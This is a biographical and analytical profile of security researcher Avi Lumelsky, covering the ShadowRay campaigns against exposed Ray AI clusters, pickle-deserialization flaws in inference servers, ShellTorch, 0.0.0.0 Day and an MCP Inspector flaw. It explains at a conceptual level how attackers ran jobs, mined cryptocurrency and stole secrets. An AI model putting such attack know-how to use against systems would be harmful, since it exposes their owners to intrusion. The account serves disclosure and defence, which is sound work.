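# Avi Lumelsky: career and security research on AI software

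## From military intelligence and machine learning to Oligo Security

Avi Lumelsky is an Israeli software engineer and security researcher. He looks for weaknesses in the software underneath AI systems, such as programs that spread training over many machines or run finished models for users. He works at Oligo Security, an Israeli company that sells tools for watching software while it runs. His best-known work is a pair of reports, written with colleagues in 2024 and 2025, on a series of attacks against servers running Ray, a popular framework for AI work. Oligo named the attacks ShadowRay. Before joining Oligo, he spent about six years in military intelligence and then almost four years making neural networks run faster.

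### Some basic concepts

A reported security weakness in software usually gets a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A CVSS score rates its severity from 0 to 10, and 9.0 or higher counts as critical. Many of the flaws near the top of that scale allow remote code execution, which means an attacker can run their own programs on someone else's machine over a network. The attacker can then copy data, steal passwords or use the machine's computing power.

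Sometimes a party, often the software's maker, denies that the behaviour reported in a catalogue entry is a vulnerability, and the entry is then marked as a disputed CVE. Most companies find their weak spots with scanners, programs that compare the software a company uses against the catalogue, and a scanner that skips disputed entries does not report them. Oligo uses the term "shadow vulnerability" for a weakness that ordinary code scanners do not report, for this reason or another. The term is useful, but Oligo also sells a product that it says catches what scanners miss.

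That kind of product is called runtime security. Unlike a scanner, which inspects code before anyone runs it, a runtime tool watches the running program and reacts when, for example, a library that normally only resizes images tries to open a command line.

Ray is an open-source framework, maintained by the company Anyscale, for spreading AI and Python work over many machines. A group of machines working as one system is called a cluster, and each machine in it is a node. An inference server runs a trained AI model and answers requests to it.

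An exposed server can be reached from the internet, while a compromised server is one that somebody has broken into. News stories tend to confuse the two. Anyone with a network scanner can count exposed servers, but counting compromised ones takes evidence from inside the machines or from the attackers' systems, so counts of compromised servers are nearly always less reliable.

Finally, a program that listens on the network address 0.0.0.0 accepts traffic from every network connection the machine has. The usual alternative, localhost, accepts traffic only from the same machine. Developers often choose 0.0.0.0 because it works immediately, but without a firewall in front of the machine, it exposes the program to the whole internet.

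### Unit 8200 and two start-ups

The detailed dates of Lumelsky's career come from *Avi Lumelsky*, a profile on Stackforce, a site about technology workers. Parts of it are in the first person, so the wording is probably his own. Biographies from his employer and from conferences confirm that he worked in intelligence, then at the AI company Deci, then at Oligo, but they don't confirm the months.

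By that account he served from February 2014 to March 2020 in Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence and cyber unit. He was a software engineer until March 2017, then a security researcher until November 2018, and returned after a gap of about three months as a cyber security expert. The skills listed for that last role include red teaming, which means attacking your own organisation's systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does. The Org, which publishes company organisation charts, adds that he built a team that managed the unit's defensive security. His biography for a 2026 conference run by OWASP (2026), a software security non-profit, gives only "elite Israeli intelligence units".

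Alongside this he co-founded Corr.BI, which made a business intelligence platform, software that turns data into information managers can use to make decisions. Stackforce dates the company from July 2016 to April 2018. Lumelsky ran research and development there and, by his own account, wrote most of the code. Another start-up, Sealed.ai, bought Corr.BI in 2018, and he led a software development team at Sealed.ai from November 2018 to May 2019. The team built a profiling framework based on open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is information gathered from publicly available sources. The term is unrelated to open-source software. Part of the job was to study internet services every day to see what could be learned from them.

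Corr.BI existed entirely within his listed years at Unit 8200, and the Sealed.ai job runs about three months into his last role at the unit. He may have held these positions at the same time, or the listed months may be approximate. The order of events is clear enough either way, and the difference does not affect his later work.

### Deci and the craft of making models fast

In March 2020 Lumelsky joined Deci, an Israeli AI company that the chip maker NVIDIA later bought. Stackforce lists him as a deep learning software engineer there until June 2022, then a software architect until January 2024. Oligo Security's author page for him describes his work at Deci as model optimization.

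A trained neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions on tables of numbers. Training sets these numbers. Running the trained network, which engineers call inference, uses time and memory on every request. Model optimization reduces both, and even a small reduction per request is worthwhile for a company that answers millions of requests a day.

Some of it happens in graph compilers, which Stackforce lists among his skills. A graph compiler rewrites the model's chain of operations into a shorter one that gives the same answer. It might merge three consecutive steps into one, so the chip doesn't have to write two intermediate results to memory and fetch them back. If the ready-made operations are still too slow, an engineer can write new ones in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its graphics chips, which Stackforce also lists. A third technique, standard in the field,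 is to store the model's numbers less precisely. A model with 7 billion numbers takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 7 gigabytes at 8 bits, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

None of this is security work, but it teaches engineers the things a security researcher needs to know first. To find out whether a speed-up holds under real traffic, an engineer has to load the model into an inference server, send it requests and measure how long the answers take. Anyone who does this for years learns how these servers read model files, which network ports they open, and which management commands they accept and from whom. If a server loads model files from anyone, and the file format can contain code, a stranger can use this convenience feature to run programs on the machine.

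The connection between the two jobs is an inference, though his work at Oligo fits it well. The posts Oligo Security lists under his name include ones on TorchServe, a server for models built with the PyTorch library; Keras, a library for building neural networks; and Meta's Llama Stack.

According to public profiles, he took an MBA programme at ThePower, a business school in Madrid, between 2020 and 2022. The Org also lists a certificate from NVIDIA's training arm for a course on programming graphics chips with CUDA and Python. The profiles show no university degree in computing.

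### The post at Oligo

Lumelsky joined Oligo in January 2024 as "AI Security Researcher @ CTO Office", according to Stackforce. He works in the office of the chief technology officer (CTO) but is not the CTO himself. Stackforce also lists him as "CTO" at the top of its page, which looks like a misreading of the job title. Secure AI Summit (2024) gave the full title when he spoke there in June 2024, and OWASP shortened it to "AI Security Researcher" two years later. The latest public record of him at the company is from August 2026, when Oligo Security's *Join Oligo at Blackhat* (2026) announced him as a speaker at Black Hat USA, one of the largest security conferences.

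His job is to find vulnerabilities in open-source AI projects. According to a Microsoft speaker biography, his work has led to reports for Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft itself. His author page at Oligo lists 22 blog posts and ten general guides to topics such as prompt injection. The earliest post dates from around the first ShadowRay report, and the latest, from the end of 2025, covers a remote code execution flaw in React and Next.js, two widely used tools for building websites. Most of the posts are vulnerability research, but a few plainly promote Oligo's product, such as one on how Oligo finds "1100% More Vulnerable Functions".

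He also maintains open-source projects in eBPF, a technology closely related to Oligo's business. eBPF lets engineers load small programs into the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which checks them for safety before running them. These programs use probes to observe other software on the machine without changing it. A kernel probe fires when the kernel does something, such as opening a file for a program. A user probe fires when a chosen function in an application or one of its libraries runs. The difference matters for security because a kernel probe shows that a program opened a password file, while user probes can help show which library was behind it. One of Lumelsky's posts for Oligo is about choosing between user and kernel probes.

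### What Oligo sells

Nadav Czerninski, Gal Elbaz and Avshalom Hilu founded Oligo in 2022, and it has 90 employees, according to *Oligo*, an interview with the company's director of research on the Israeli technology news site CTech. The product tracks which libraries and functions are running inside an application and blocks malicious actions as they happen, without shutting the application down. In its Black Hat announcement, Oligo advertises that it does this with "zero false positives" and no effect on performance, a standard few tools that raise alarms could meet.

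On 4 August 2026, the business newspaper Globes reported that Oligo had raised $60 million in a new funding round (*Israeli runtime security co Oligo raises $60m*, 2026). The venture capital firm Ballistic Ventures led the round, and the other backers included the technology entrepreneur Eyal Waldman, according to Halperin (2026) in the Israeli trade magazine *People and Computers*. The news site Walla (2026) put the total raised since the company's founding at $140 million.

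Oligo's research is connected to its fundraising. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli cyber startup Oligo Security doubles valuation with $60 Million round* introduced the round by citing Oligo's exposure of flaws in AI infrastructure and web browsers, which is largely work that Lumelsky took part in. He was due to speak at Black Hat two days after the announcement. Security companies commonly work this way, and it does not make the findings wrong, since other researchers can test a reported flaw and the software's maker has every reason to. But Oligo has a motive to describe each finding as large, new and undetectable by ordinary scanners, so those claims deserve a second look.

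### Collaborators

Lumelsky's most frequent collaborator is Gal Elbaz, Oligo's co-founder and CTO. Elbaz began as a security engineer in Israeli military intelligence, then became a senior security researcher at Check Point, a large Israeli security company. He played a key role in building the research team there, according to SC Media's *Gal Elbaz*. Guy Kaplan, another Oligo researcher, previously led a military cryptographic research team.

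Uri Katz is Oligo's director of research. He is self-taught and came from Claroty, a company that protects industrial equipment, where he helped build the vulnerability research group. He led that group to first place at Pwn2Own Miami 2023, a contest in which teams break into real products for prizes. At Oligo he led AirBorne, a research project on flaws in Apple's AirPlay.

In the CTech interview, Katz describes a team that mostly doesn't divide its work. Some research sits closer to the CTO's office, where Lumelsky works, and some closer to product development, but the same people end up working on the same problems. Katz compares the group to a soccer team rather than a collection of superstars. This makes it hard to tell what Lumelsky himself discovered, since his name on an Oligo report shows that he took part but seldom shows what he contributed.

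The team also relies on AI. Katz gives the example of a flaw in Apache Tomcat, a common web server, which the researchers found by hand after several AI tools had missed it. Once they understood the flaw, AI helped them write a working attack in under an hour, which Katz says would normally take an experienced researcher days. Katz concludes that research goes deeper when a human guides it. One bug is weak evidence for that, and AI tools change quickly.

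### Talks

Lumelsky has presented his research at security conferences every year since he joined Oligo, nearly always with Elbaz. The following list comes from conference programmes and recordings.

| Date | Venue | Talk | Co-speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June 2024 | Secure AI Summit | On ShellTorch, a set of flaws in TorchServe | Gal Elbaz |
| August 2024 | DEF CON 32, AppSec Village, Las Vegas | "0.0.0.0 Day: Exploiting Localhost APIs From the Browser" | Gal Elbaz |
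| 2025 | BlueHat IL, Microsoft's security conference in Israel | "0.0.0.0 Day: Exploiting Localhost APIs From the Browser" | Gal Elbaz |
| 2025 | German OWASP Day | "Pwn My Ride: Jailbreaking Cars with CarPlay" | None listed |
| 26 June 2026 | OWASP Global AppSec EU, Vienna | "When AI Attacks AI", on ShadowRay | Gal Elbaz |
| 6 August 2026 | Black Hat USA, Las Vegas | "When AI Turns Against Itself", on ShadowRay | Gal Elbaz |

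The DEF CON entry is based on a notice by Handelman (2024), in *0 0 0 0 Day Exploiting Localhost APIs From The Browser*, which misprints the speakers' names as "Avi Lumel, skyGal Elbaz", though they are clearly Avi Lumelsky and Gal Elbaz. The year and title for BlueHat IL come from Thinkst's *0.0.0.0 Day* (2025), an entry in an index of security talks, and Microsoft's speaker page lists Lumelsky and Elbaz one after the other. The two 2026 entries follow the published programmes.

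Oligo also gave a "Pwn My Ride" talk at DEF CON in 2025. Oligo Security's follow-up article, *Pwn My Ride*, appears under Lumelsky's name, but that alone does not establish that he was a speaker, so the table omits the talk.

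## ShadowRay: the attacks on Ray servers reported in 2024 and 2025

Developers need a framework like Ray because the largest AI models do not fit in the memory of one machine. Developers write ordinary Python, and Ray divides the work among the machines in a cluster, runs the pieces and collects the results. Anyscale lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users.

Other programs can submit jobs to a Ray cluster over the network, check on them and delete them through the Jobs API. A job can be a Python program or any other command that the machine's operating system can run. Ray runs it and keeps the output. The Jobs API uses the same network port as Ray's dashboard, a web page that shows the nodes and the jobs they have run. By default, neither required a login.

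Anyone who could reach the dashboard could submit their own program as a job, without needing a password or exploiting a programming error. This is convenient on a closed company network, but some dashboards were open to the internet. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* attributes much of the exposure to ready-made deployment files, which companies copy to get started quickly and which set the dashboard to listen on 0.0.0.0. The official guide for running Ray on Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines, did the same. The industry experts Oligo spoke to had not heard of the Jobs API.

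### Who discovered the flaw

In 2023, three parties reported a total of five flaws in Ray: the security firm Bishop Fox, the researcher Sierra Haex, and Protect AI, which runs the huntr platform for reporting bugs in AI software. Lumelsky and his colleagues did not discover the flaw used in the ShadowRay attacks.

Bishop Fox (2023) found the missing login on 22 August 2023, told Anyscale six days later and published its findings on 27 November. Haex reported the same problem to huntr at around the same time, but the reports went no further because Anyscale regarded the behaviour as intended. Bishop Fox also reported two other flaws that Protect AI had already passed on to Anyscale. Protect AI did not list the missing login as a vulnerability, but it did publish a module for exploiting it with Metasploit, a common toolkit for testing break-ins.

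The missing login was catalogued as CVE-2023-48022. *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), its entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD, dates it to 28 November 2023. *CVE-2023-48022*, its entry in OSV, Google's database of open-source flaws, gives it a CVSS score of 9.8. The score is that high because the attack is simple, works over a network and needs neither an account nor any action by the victim, and because a successful attacker can read data, change it and stop the machine from working.

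Anyscale fixed the other four flaws but denies that this one is a vulnerability, so the CVE is disputed. When Oligo checked in March 2024, Google's database did not contain the CVE.

A break-in could also spread beyond Ray. Bishop Fox pointed out that in a typical installation on Amazon's cloud, Ray's nodes had full permissions by default over the owner's rented machines and file storage. An attacker who took over a node could try to gain those permissions.

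### The first campaign

VentureBeat names Lumelsky, Guy Kaplan and Gal Elbaz as the researchers behind Oligo's March 2024 report, which showed that attackers were already using the flaw. Much of their evidence came from the victims' dashboards. Ray keeps a history of past jobs, and an open dashboard shows it to any visitor. The attackers had submitted their programs as jobs, so the history included their commands.

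The oldest break-in in these histories dates from 5 September 2023, when somebody used a job to open a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine back to the attacker's that gives the attacker a command line. This was eight days after Bishop Fox wrote to Anyscale and twelve weeks before the CVE entry appeared. Ray's public documentation explained how to submit jobs, so the timing does not necessarily mean that anything leaked.

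A second, weaker trace also dates from 5 September 2023. On 21 February 2024 somebody installed the first cryptocurrency miner that the researchers noticed. A miner is a program that uses a machine's processors to earn digital money for whoever controls it. Internet records showed that the network address involved had accepted connections on the relevant port since 5 September, so a machine was reachable, but this doesn't show that anyone had broken in. Oligo's statement that attackers had "at least 7 months" also slightly overstates the period, because late March is a little under seven months after 5 September.

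The job histories also showed attackers copying files of password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to unscramble later. Several kinds of miner were running, and one contained the attacker's username at a mining pool, where many miners combine their computing power and share the proceeds. The researchers found that username in 148th place out of 3,216 in the pool's public ranking.

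Oligo Security's researchers found many other secrets on the compromised machines, including database passwords, private keys for logging in to further machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Since attackers had broken into these machines, it is sensible to treat the secrets as stolen. But Oligo's report mostly describes what attackers could do with them, such as draining payment accounts or replacing a company's models on Hugging Face with infected ones, and gives no example of either happening. The Record's *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say* reported that hackers had "leaked a trove of sensitive information", though Oligo's own wording was close to that.

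Oligo reported the OpenAI tokens to OpenAI, notified numerous affected companies and offered them help with repairs.

The researchers inferred from similar patterns on many clusters that the same people had targeted them. From the scale and order of events, they judged that these people were "probably part of a well-established hacking group". This evidence is weak. The attack was easy, and the miners and some of the other tools were free to download, so unconnected attackers could have left similar traces.

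The number of victims is also uncertain. Oligo wrote that attackers had compromised "thousands" of servers and that it had found "hundreds" of compromised clusters. Both can be true, because a cluster has many nodes and may show only one dashboard to the internet. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 315 exposed Ray hosts on 28 March 2024, according to its alert *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024). That count fits a few hundred clusters. It is harder to reconcile with the "few thousand" exposed servers that Oligo later said it had observed at the time, unless many owners closed their dashboards within days of the report or the two companies counted differently.

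On 29 March 2024, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded a working demonstration of an exploit but no attacks. It rated exploitation as "poc", for proof of concept, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2023-48022 (GCVE-0-2023-48022)* (2023), a Luxembourg security centre's copy of the catalogue entry. The assessment came so soon after Oligo's report that the agency may not have taken it into account.

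### The estimate of almost a billion dollars

Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power attackers might have compromised were worth "almost a billion USD". It did not publish the number of machines or the mix of prices behind this estimate. The only price it gave was the highest, $858,480 a year ($98 an hour) to rent a single machine with graphics chips from Amazon on demand.

At that price, a billion dollars pays for about 1,165 machines for a year:

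$1,000,000,000 ÷ $858,480 ≈ 1,165

For seven months instead of a year, it would pay for about 2,000. Either number is possible if attackers really had compromised thousands of servers, but only if most were among the most expensive machines Amazon rents out, because cheaper ones would quickly bring the total down.

Even if the arithmetic is right, the result is the rental value of the machines, not a measure of what the victims lost or the attackers earned. Many victims would have paid for their machines anyway, and lost only the share of computing power that the miners took. Oligo did not estimate the attackers' earnings.

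Other accounts soon dropped this distinction. VentureBeat rounded the figure up to $1 billion. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) summarised a case study for ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE. It described the sum as the users' cost "to pay for hijacked machines and compute time", which suggests that users were actually charged that amount.

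MITRE also runs ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of how attackers behave. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* (2024) lists the first campaign as C0045, dates it from September 2023 to March 2024 and identifies ten techniques, including stealing password hashes and hijacking computing power. The entry repeats Oligo's claim that this was the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through flaws in AI infrastructure, but attributes it to "security researchers". The campaign's data file, MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay (C0045)*, cites Oligo's March 2024 report as its source, so these researchers are Oligo's. The listing shows that MITRE found the report credible enough to include, but it is not a second investigation, so the "first known" claim still rests on Oligo alone.

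### ShadowRay 2.0

In *ShadowRay 2.0*, published on 18 November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz reported a second campaign that used the same flaw. They had returned to the subject after noticing that some of Oligo's customers ran Ray, though they say the attackers did not target those customers. They described the attackers as entirely new, with different techniques. The group used the name IronErn440 on GitLab, a site for storing and sharing code, and may have been active since September 2024.

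The attackers first sent a harmless test job to Ray dashboards across the internet. The job told each machine to contact an address the attackers were watching, which showed them which machines would run their programs. Another job counted the processors and graphics chips. The attackers then used Ray's scheduler, which assigns work to nodes, to start their malicious program on every node in the cluster, so they didn't have to break into the machines one by one, as intruders on an ordinary network often do.

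The miners were harder to spot than those of the first campaign. Some were set to use about 60% of a cluster's computing power, leaving enough for the owner's work to continue, and they ran under names that looked like normal parts of Linux. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the graphics chips as idle while programs were using almost 24 gigabytes of their memory. Compromised machines fetched the latest version of the attackers' code from GitLab every 15 minutes. The code also shut down other criminals' miners, because several groups were competing for the same machines.

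Besides the mining, Lumelsky and Elbaz found a tool for knocking websites offline by overloading them. It was aimed at a port that mining pools often use, so the targets may have been rivals. The two researchers also report that the attackers took database passwords. One server gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. According to a caption, the archive would unpack to petabytes, but this is hard to believe because it would have to expand more than 4,000 times.

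Compromised clusters also sent the test job to other clusters to find new victims. Lumelsky and Elbaz call the result a self-propagating botnet, meaning a network of hijacked machines that grows by itself. In their step-by-step description, however, a hijacked cluster searches for new victims, but the attacker receives the signal and sends the full program. They believe the whole process was automated, mainly because the attackers recovered so fast whenever someone shut them down.

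GitLab removed the group's account on 5 November 2025 after a report from Oligo. On 10 November the group opened a new code repository on GitHub, a similar site. GitHub blocked it on 17 November, and the group had another account within two hours.

The researchers judged that an AI model had written some of the attack code because it contained tidy explanatory comments and pointless status messages, which language models often produce and criminals have little reason to write. According to one comment, warnings were now suppressed "as well", as if in answer to a request. The attackers later removed the comments. The style makes AI authorship a reasonable guess, although people sometimes write tidy code too, and it doesn't show how much the AI contributed. In CyberScoop's August 2026 article *Open-source software’s archenemy TeamPCP goes back further than anyone thought*, Oligo's research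 director Uri Katz also pointed to how the code changed to suit each environment faster than the team was used to seeing.

The largest cluster described in the report had more than a thousand nodes. Lumelsky and Elbaz put its cost at $4 million a year in one passage and at over $3 million in another. Even the higher figure is less than $4,000 per node a year, under 1/200 of the top price quoted in 2024. At that price, the first campaign would have had to involve at least 250,000 machines for their total cost to reach a billion dollars.

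The figures for exposed servers are also inconsistent. Lumelsky and Elbaz give more than 230,000 in the introduction and over 200,000 further on, based on data from Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. They describe the growth as tenfold, but also say they had seen only a few thousand exposed servers in 2024, which would make the new total only a few tens of thousands.

Whichever figure is right, it counts exposed servers, not compromised ones. Some were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to watch attackers, and the report does not estimate how many. It says only that "a portion" of the total was vulnerable or already compromised. *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* (Underhill, 2025) describes the servers as exposed. Hive Pro's *ShadowRay Strikes Back* instead describes a campaign that exploits the flaw "to compromise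 over 200,000 exposed Ray servers", but nobody has published evidence that that many were compromised.

### The link to TeamPCP

In August 2026, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2026) attributed the second campaign to TeamPCP in *New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0*. TeamPCP is a criminal group that had become notorious that year for planting malicious code in open-source software. CyberScoop reported that the group had tampered with more than 1,000 software packages in under four months.

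The best evidence connects the hijacked clusters to the IronErn440 account. From 15 October to 2 November 2025, a compromised Ray cluster had a reverse shell open to a network address. According to GitLab's login data, somebody logged in to the account from the same address between 2 and 4 November. Lumelsky and Elbaz call the two uses simultaneous, but their timeline puts the login after the reverse shell. The evidence is still strong, and half of it comes from GitLab rather than Oligo.

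Shared servers and a web domain are the main links between the ShadowRay attacks and TeamPCP. In July 2025, a compromised Ray cluster downloaded a malicious program from that domain, which TeamPCP's GitHub profile later listed as the group's official website. "It's public, they're not even trying to hide their identity," Lumelsky told CyberScoop.

The researchers also trace the group back to attacks from 2020 onwards, through recurring file names, folder names and servers. This link is less certain, because criminals copy one another's scripts. Lumelsky and Elbaz say they cannot tell whether the older group changed its name, shared members with TeamPCP or worked closely with it. They do not connect TeamPCP to the campaign of 2023 and 2024, whose attackers remain unidentified.

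## Other disclosures, from AI servers to browsers and AirPlay

In the ShadowRay reports, Lumelsky and his colleagues described criminals using a flaw that other people had found. Most of his other research posts concern flaws that Oligo's own researchers found and reported to the software's makers before publishing. But Oligo also lists posts under his name explaining flaws in CUPS, the usual printing system on Linux, and the React and Next.js flaw of late 2025. Simone Margaritelli found the CUPS flaws, and Lachlan Davidson found the one in React.

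### Llama Stack

Meta introduced Llama Stack in July 2024 as an open-source framework for building applications on its Llama language models. It includes an inference server whose processes exchange messages through a library called ZeroMQ. Researchers at Oligo Security noticed that the server received these messages with a function that also turned them back into Python objects. Oligo's *CVE-2024-50050* explains that anyone who could reach the server's message port could use this function to run their own programs on the machine.

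A program keeps its data in memory as objects, such as a date or a list of numbers. To send an object over a network, the program turns it into a string of bytes (serialization), and the receiver turns the bytes back into an object (deserialization). Some formats, such as JSON, can only describe data like text, numbers and lists, so the worst a stranger can send is wrong data.

Python's own format, pickle, can store nearly any Python object because the pickled data can include an instruction to rebuild the object by calling a function with specific inputs. For a date, that would be the function that creates dates. But the sender chooses the function and can pick one that runs an operating system command. The command runs while the receiver is unpacking the message, so inspecting the object afterwards is too late to stop it.

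Programmers have long known this about pickle, and it does no harm between programs that trust each other. But Llama Stack unpickled whatever arrived at a network port that required no login. The two-line function responsible had been part of pyzmq, the Python version of ZeroMQ, for about eight years. Pyzmq's maintainer agreed that it was unsafe with untrusted data, but replied that Meta, not pyzmq, had chosen to use it on an open port. Pyzmq's documentation now has a clear warning.

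Oligo reported the flaw on 29 September 2024. On 10 October Meta released version 0.0.41, which sends JSON instead of pickle. The flaw was in Meta's default inference code, so companies that connected Llama Stack to an outside service such as Amazon's Bedrock were not at risk.

Meta gave the flaw a CVSS score of 6.3, which is medium. The security company Snyk gave it 9.8 under CVSS version 3.1 and 9.3 under version 4.0, both critical. According to the breakdown in Tenable's *CVE-2024-50050* (2024), the lower score is based on the assumption that the attacker already has some access rights and can do only limited damage. Assuming prior access may make sense if outsiders can't normally reach the port, but assuming limited damage is hard to defend, because an attacker who can run programs on a server can do whatever the server's own software can do. The US agency CISA rated the technical impact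 as "total", according to the catalogue entry on GCVE (2024), and had no record of anyone exploiting the flaw.

### ShadowMQ

Oligo's researchers then looked for the same mistake elsewhere. Lumelsky's *ShadowMQ* (November 2025) reported it in five more inference servers: vLLM and SGLang, both popular open-source projects; NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM; Modular's Max Server; and Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research framework.

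He attributes the spread to copying. Developers of inference servers care most about speed and borrow one another's designs, sometimes whole files at a time. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. A developer who copies a file for its fast message handling also copies the unsafe function call. Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem, because the function works correctly unless someone sends a malicious message. Fixing the original file doesn't fix the copy, which belongs to a separate project. Scanners miss the copy because it has no library name or version to look up.

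Lumelsky's team first noticed the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack. He documents copying from vLLM to SGLang and on to Modular, but gives no example of a copied file at Meta or NVIDIA, whose programmers may have picked the same convenient function independently. His evidence therefore doesn't establish the claim in The Hacker News (2025) that the root cause traces to Meta's Llama framework.

By his account, the six projects stood as follows in November 2025:

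| Project | CVE | Fix | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | JSON instead of pickle | October 2024 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | A new engine without the flaw became the default | May 2025 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | The server checks a signature on each message | May 2025 |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Msgpack, another data format, instead of pickle | June 2025 |
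| SGLang | None listed | Incomplete | – |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None listed | None | – |

The fixes differ in strength. With JSON or msgpack, a message can no longer specify which function the receiver calls. NVIDIA's signature depends on a key that sender and receiver share, so it works only while the key stays secret. The change to vLLM protects users of the default engine, but not necessarily those who choose the old one. Lumelsky gives NVIDIA's flaw a score of 9.3, which he attributes to NVD.

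He also found thousands of ZeroMQ ports open to the internet. Many kinds of software use ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and he writes only that some of the ports clearly belonged to working inference servers. The number of vulnerable AI servers is therefore unknown, and he reports no attacks on them.

### ShellTorch, Keras and Ollama

Oligo had found a similar mistake before Lumelsky arrived. In July 2023, six months before he joined, the company reported a set of flaws, which it named ShellTorch, in TorchServe, the PyTorch model server that Amazon and Meta maintained. The Register credits the public report that October to Idan Levcovich, Guy Kaplan and Gal Elbaz. The maintainers thank Oligo as a company in their advisory, which GCVE's *GHSA-8fxr-qfr9-p34w* (2023) reproduces. Neither source mentions Lumelsky.

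TorchServe has a management interface for loading new models. According to its documentation, only programs on the same machine could reach the interface, but by default it listened on 0.0.0.0 and required no login. The server would also fetch model files from any web address. Since a PyTorch model can come with Python code, a stranger could make the server download a malicious model and run its code. TorchServe also read settings files with a library that, like pickle, could build dangerous objects.

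Oligo Security gave the web address flaw, CVE-2023-43654, a severity score of 9.8 and the settings file flaw a 9.9. SecurityWeek noted that PyTorch's developers rated the first flaw high, one step below critical.

The maintainers repaired the settings file flaw in August 2023, and Meta closed the management interface to outsiders by 2 October. They added only a warning for the web address flaw. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2023-43654*, users are responsible for restricting the addresses themselves. Meta downplayed the flaws and told reporters that it had addressed them. Nine months later, Katz, Lumelsky and Kaplan (2024) wrote in *Shelltorch Explained* that the web address flaw still existed unless the owner changed the settings. These statements can both be true because the flaw remained, but strangers could no longer reach it on a server with the new defaults.

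Lumelsky's documented contributions are that walkthrough and a talk he gave with Elbaz about two weeks earlier. The walkthrough contains details that Oligo had held back at Amazon's and Meta's request, including an easier attack that needs only the model's Python code. It also describes a fourth flaw, which let a model archive write files outside its intended folder. The researchers uploaded a malicious model to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and found that the site did not scan the model's settings file.

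Two of his other 2024 posts also concern software that runs models. "TensorFlow Keras Downgrade Attack" describes a way around the fix for CVE-2024-3660, a flaw that let a Keras model file run code when loaded. A downgrade attack makes software fall back on an older format or mode that the fix does not cover. "More Models, More ProbLLMs" is about Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. Oligo Security counts shadow vulnerabilities in Ollama among its team's most notable discoveries.

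### 0.0.0.0 Day

In August 2024, Lumelsky described how a public website could use a visitor's browser to reach programs running on the visitor's own computer. Many of the programs that developers run on their computers listen only on localhost and require no password, because no outsider should be able to reach them. But the browser runs on the same computer, and any web page can make it send requests.

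Browsers already had a defence called CORS, which stops a web page from reading another server's reply without that server's permission. But the request still arrives, and one request can be enough for an attack if the program receiving it accepts commands. Google was therefore adding a second defence to Chrome, Private Network Access, which blocks requests from public websites to localhost or a private network.

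Google's list of private addresses did not include 0.0.0.0. Under internet standards, nobody should use it as a destination, but on macOS and Linux a request to 0.0.0.0 reaches the machine that sent it. The researchers ran a test server on localhost and sent a request to 0.0.0.0 from a page on a public domain, and the request reached the server. This method does not work on Windows.

They then used it to take over a Ray cluster on a developer's own computer. They report that attackers could also reach TorchServe and Selenium Grid, a tool for testing websites automatically, this way. A firewall at the edge of the network doesn't help, because the request comes from a browser inside the network.

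Lumelsky traces the problem to a bug report that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, received in 2006. A user complained that public websites had attacked his router. Mozilla closed the report and reopened it, and its developers argued for years over whether this was a bug. 0.0.0.0 Day is called an 18-year-old flaw because of that report, though the report concerns websites reaching private networks in general. The new discovery was the gap in Google's defence, and Firefox had no such defence.

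Oligo told the browser makers in early April 2024. They responded differently:

- Google planned to block 0.0.0.0 gradually from version 128 of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome and Microsoft Edge, and to finish by version 133.
- Apple changed WebKit, the engine inside Safari, to refuse the address. The change first appeared in test versions of iOS 18 and macOS Sequoia.
- Mozilla changed the standard that governs how browsers make requests, but set no date for blocking the address in Firefox.

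In June 2025, Lumelsky wrote in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* that the 0.0.0.0 Day flaw was still unpatched in Chromium and Firefox. Chrome 133 had come out that February, so either Google's schedule had slipped or the block was incomplete, but he does not say which. Accounts also conflict on whether Edge is affected. SC Media's *0.0.0.0 Day browser flaw enables malicious requests to local networks* lists it among the affected browsers, but the BlueHat IL talk abstract on Thinkst lists it as the only unaffected one.

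Lumelsky calls the flaw critical but gives no CVE or CVSS score for it. He also estimates that as many as 100,000 public websites may communicate with 0.0.0.0, based on 0.015% of 200 million websites. The correct result is lower:

200,000,000 × 0.00015 = 30,000

He doesn't know how many of these sites, if any, were malicious.

### MCP Inspector

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is Anthropic's standard for connecting AI models to other software, such as databases. Developers can test a connection with Anthropic's MCP Inspector, which consists of a web page and a small proxy server. The proxy starts the program under test, so it accepts requests that contain a command to run. Before version 0.14.1 of the Inspector, the proxy did not check who had sent these requests.

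Combined with 0.0.0.0 Day, this meant that a developer who followed the official quick-start guide and then opened a malicious public website could lose control of the computer. Lumelsky reports that DNS rebinding also worked. In that attack, a web domain first points to the attacker's server and then to the visitor's own machine, so the browser treats the local program as part of the attacker's website.

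NVD's *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (2025) lists GitHub's severity score of 9.4 out of 10, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) gives a similar score of 9.6 under an older version of the scoring system.

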